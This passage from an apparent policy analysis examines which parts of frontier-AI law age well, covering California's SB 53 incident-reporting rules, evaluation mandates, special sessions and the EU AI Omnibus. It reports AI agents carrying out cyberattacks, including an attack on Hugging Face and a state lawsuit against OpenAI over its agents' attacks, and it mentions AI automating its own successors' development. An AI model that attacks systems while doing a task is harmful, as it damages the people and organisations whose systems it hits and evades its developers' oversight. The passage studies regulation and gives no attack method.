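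Incident reporting is also a durable idea, but the details California attached to it aged badly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the "high bar" that kept the summer's hackings outside the definition of an incident. The deadline may also be too long. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The experts recommend 48 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took about 15 hours, so a single copy could finish two dozen such attacks in a row in 15 days.

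A broad definition of risk can still apply after AI capabilities change considerably. SB 53 treated severe cyberattacks as a possible catastrophe before models had shown what they could do to real systems. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the year after the law passed, which made the risk a documented one. Developers could start assessing it without the state having to amend its definition of catastrophic risk.

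The definition helps less with AI systems that design their successors. California's experts propose a separate duty to disclose how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development. Companies may already discuss the subject in their risk assessments, but SB 53 doesn't require this figure. If legislators had relied on a fixed list of disclosures, they would have to amend it each time a warning sign like this emerged.

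Tests go out of date fastest. A statute requiring developers to run AISI's narrow cyber suite would have lost much of its value when Mythos Preview got full marks on the longest tasks. Zero Energy would have lasted no time at all as a way to tell the best models apart. Legislators can avoid this by requiring a competent evaluation and letting the evaluator choose the test, though somebody then has to judge whether the evaluator chose well.

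General law lasts longest. In the week California's recommendations came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The suit came about four months after the Hugging Face attack and required no new AI statute. It may not succeed, and a lawsuit comes after the damage.

Most durable duties, including SB 53's incident reports, apply only to companies above some threshold, which limits how far legislators can rely on them. Legislators could set a lower threshold for duties that are cheap to comply with, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because covering a few harmless models by mistake would cost little. More expensive duties would still need a threshold that somebody keeps up to date.

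### Legislatures in a hurry

Alarm can shorten the timetable considerably. Newsom asked his experts to work on ideas he had vetoed in 2024, such as outside audits and a way to shut models down, and they needed only two months in the autumn of 2026. CalMatters attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. Estimates based on ordinary bills may therefore overstate how long a frightened legislature would take.

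But the alarm had to come first. AISI had published its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 before the attack, and no legislature appears to have amended a frontier AI law in response. When the attack happened, California's session had about six weeks left. Legislators passed AI auditing bills that were already under way, but they didn't widen the definition of a reportable incident.

Newsom suggested a special session to avoid waiting for the next regular one, fearing a delay of another six months. By early December a special session looked unlikely. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, explained that every unfinished bill had died when the two-year session ended on 30 November. The new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January,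 the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra was due to take office.

Slow procedure explains only some of this. Both chambers of California's legislature approved mandatory audits and a shutdown capability in August 2024, as part of SB 1047. If legislators pass similar requirements in 2027 and they take effect in January 2028, they will arrive 40 months after that vote. A faster review of definitions would not have shortened the wait, because the obstacle was the governor's veto.

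The EU's quickest amendment shows that a fast revision doesn't necessarily tighten the rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists later deadlines and lighter requirements for some businesses alongside new prohibitions. Companies and governments knew that the high-risk rules would begin on 2 August 2026 if negotiators failed, so everyone who wanted a delay had a date to work towards. An outdated compute threshold creates no such deadline. If nobody acts, the old number stays in force, and the people most exposed to the risk may not know it.

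The same amendment did tighten one part of the law by adding new prohibitions, including a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament, these have applied since 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. But few rules on frontier AI will have as much public support as that ban.

California may provide a better test in 2027. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". An urgency bill signed in March would take effect about eight months after the attack on Hugging Face, roughly as long as the EU took to pass the Omnibus.
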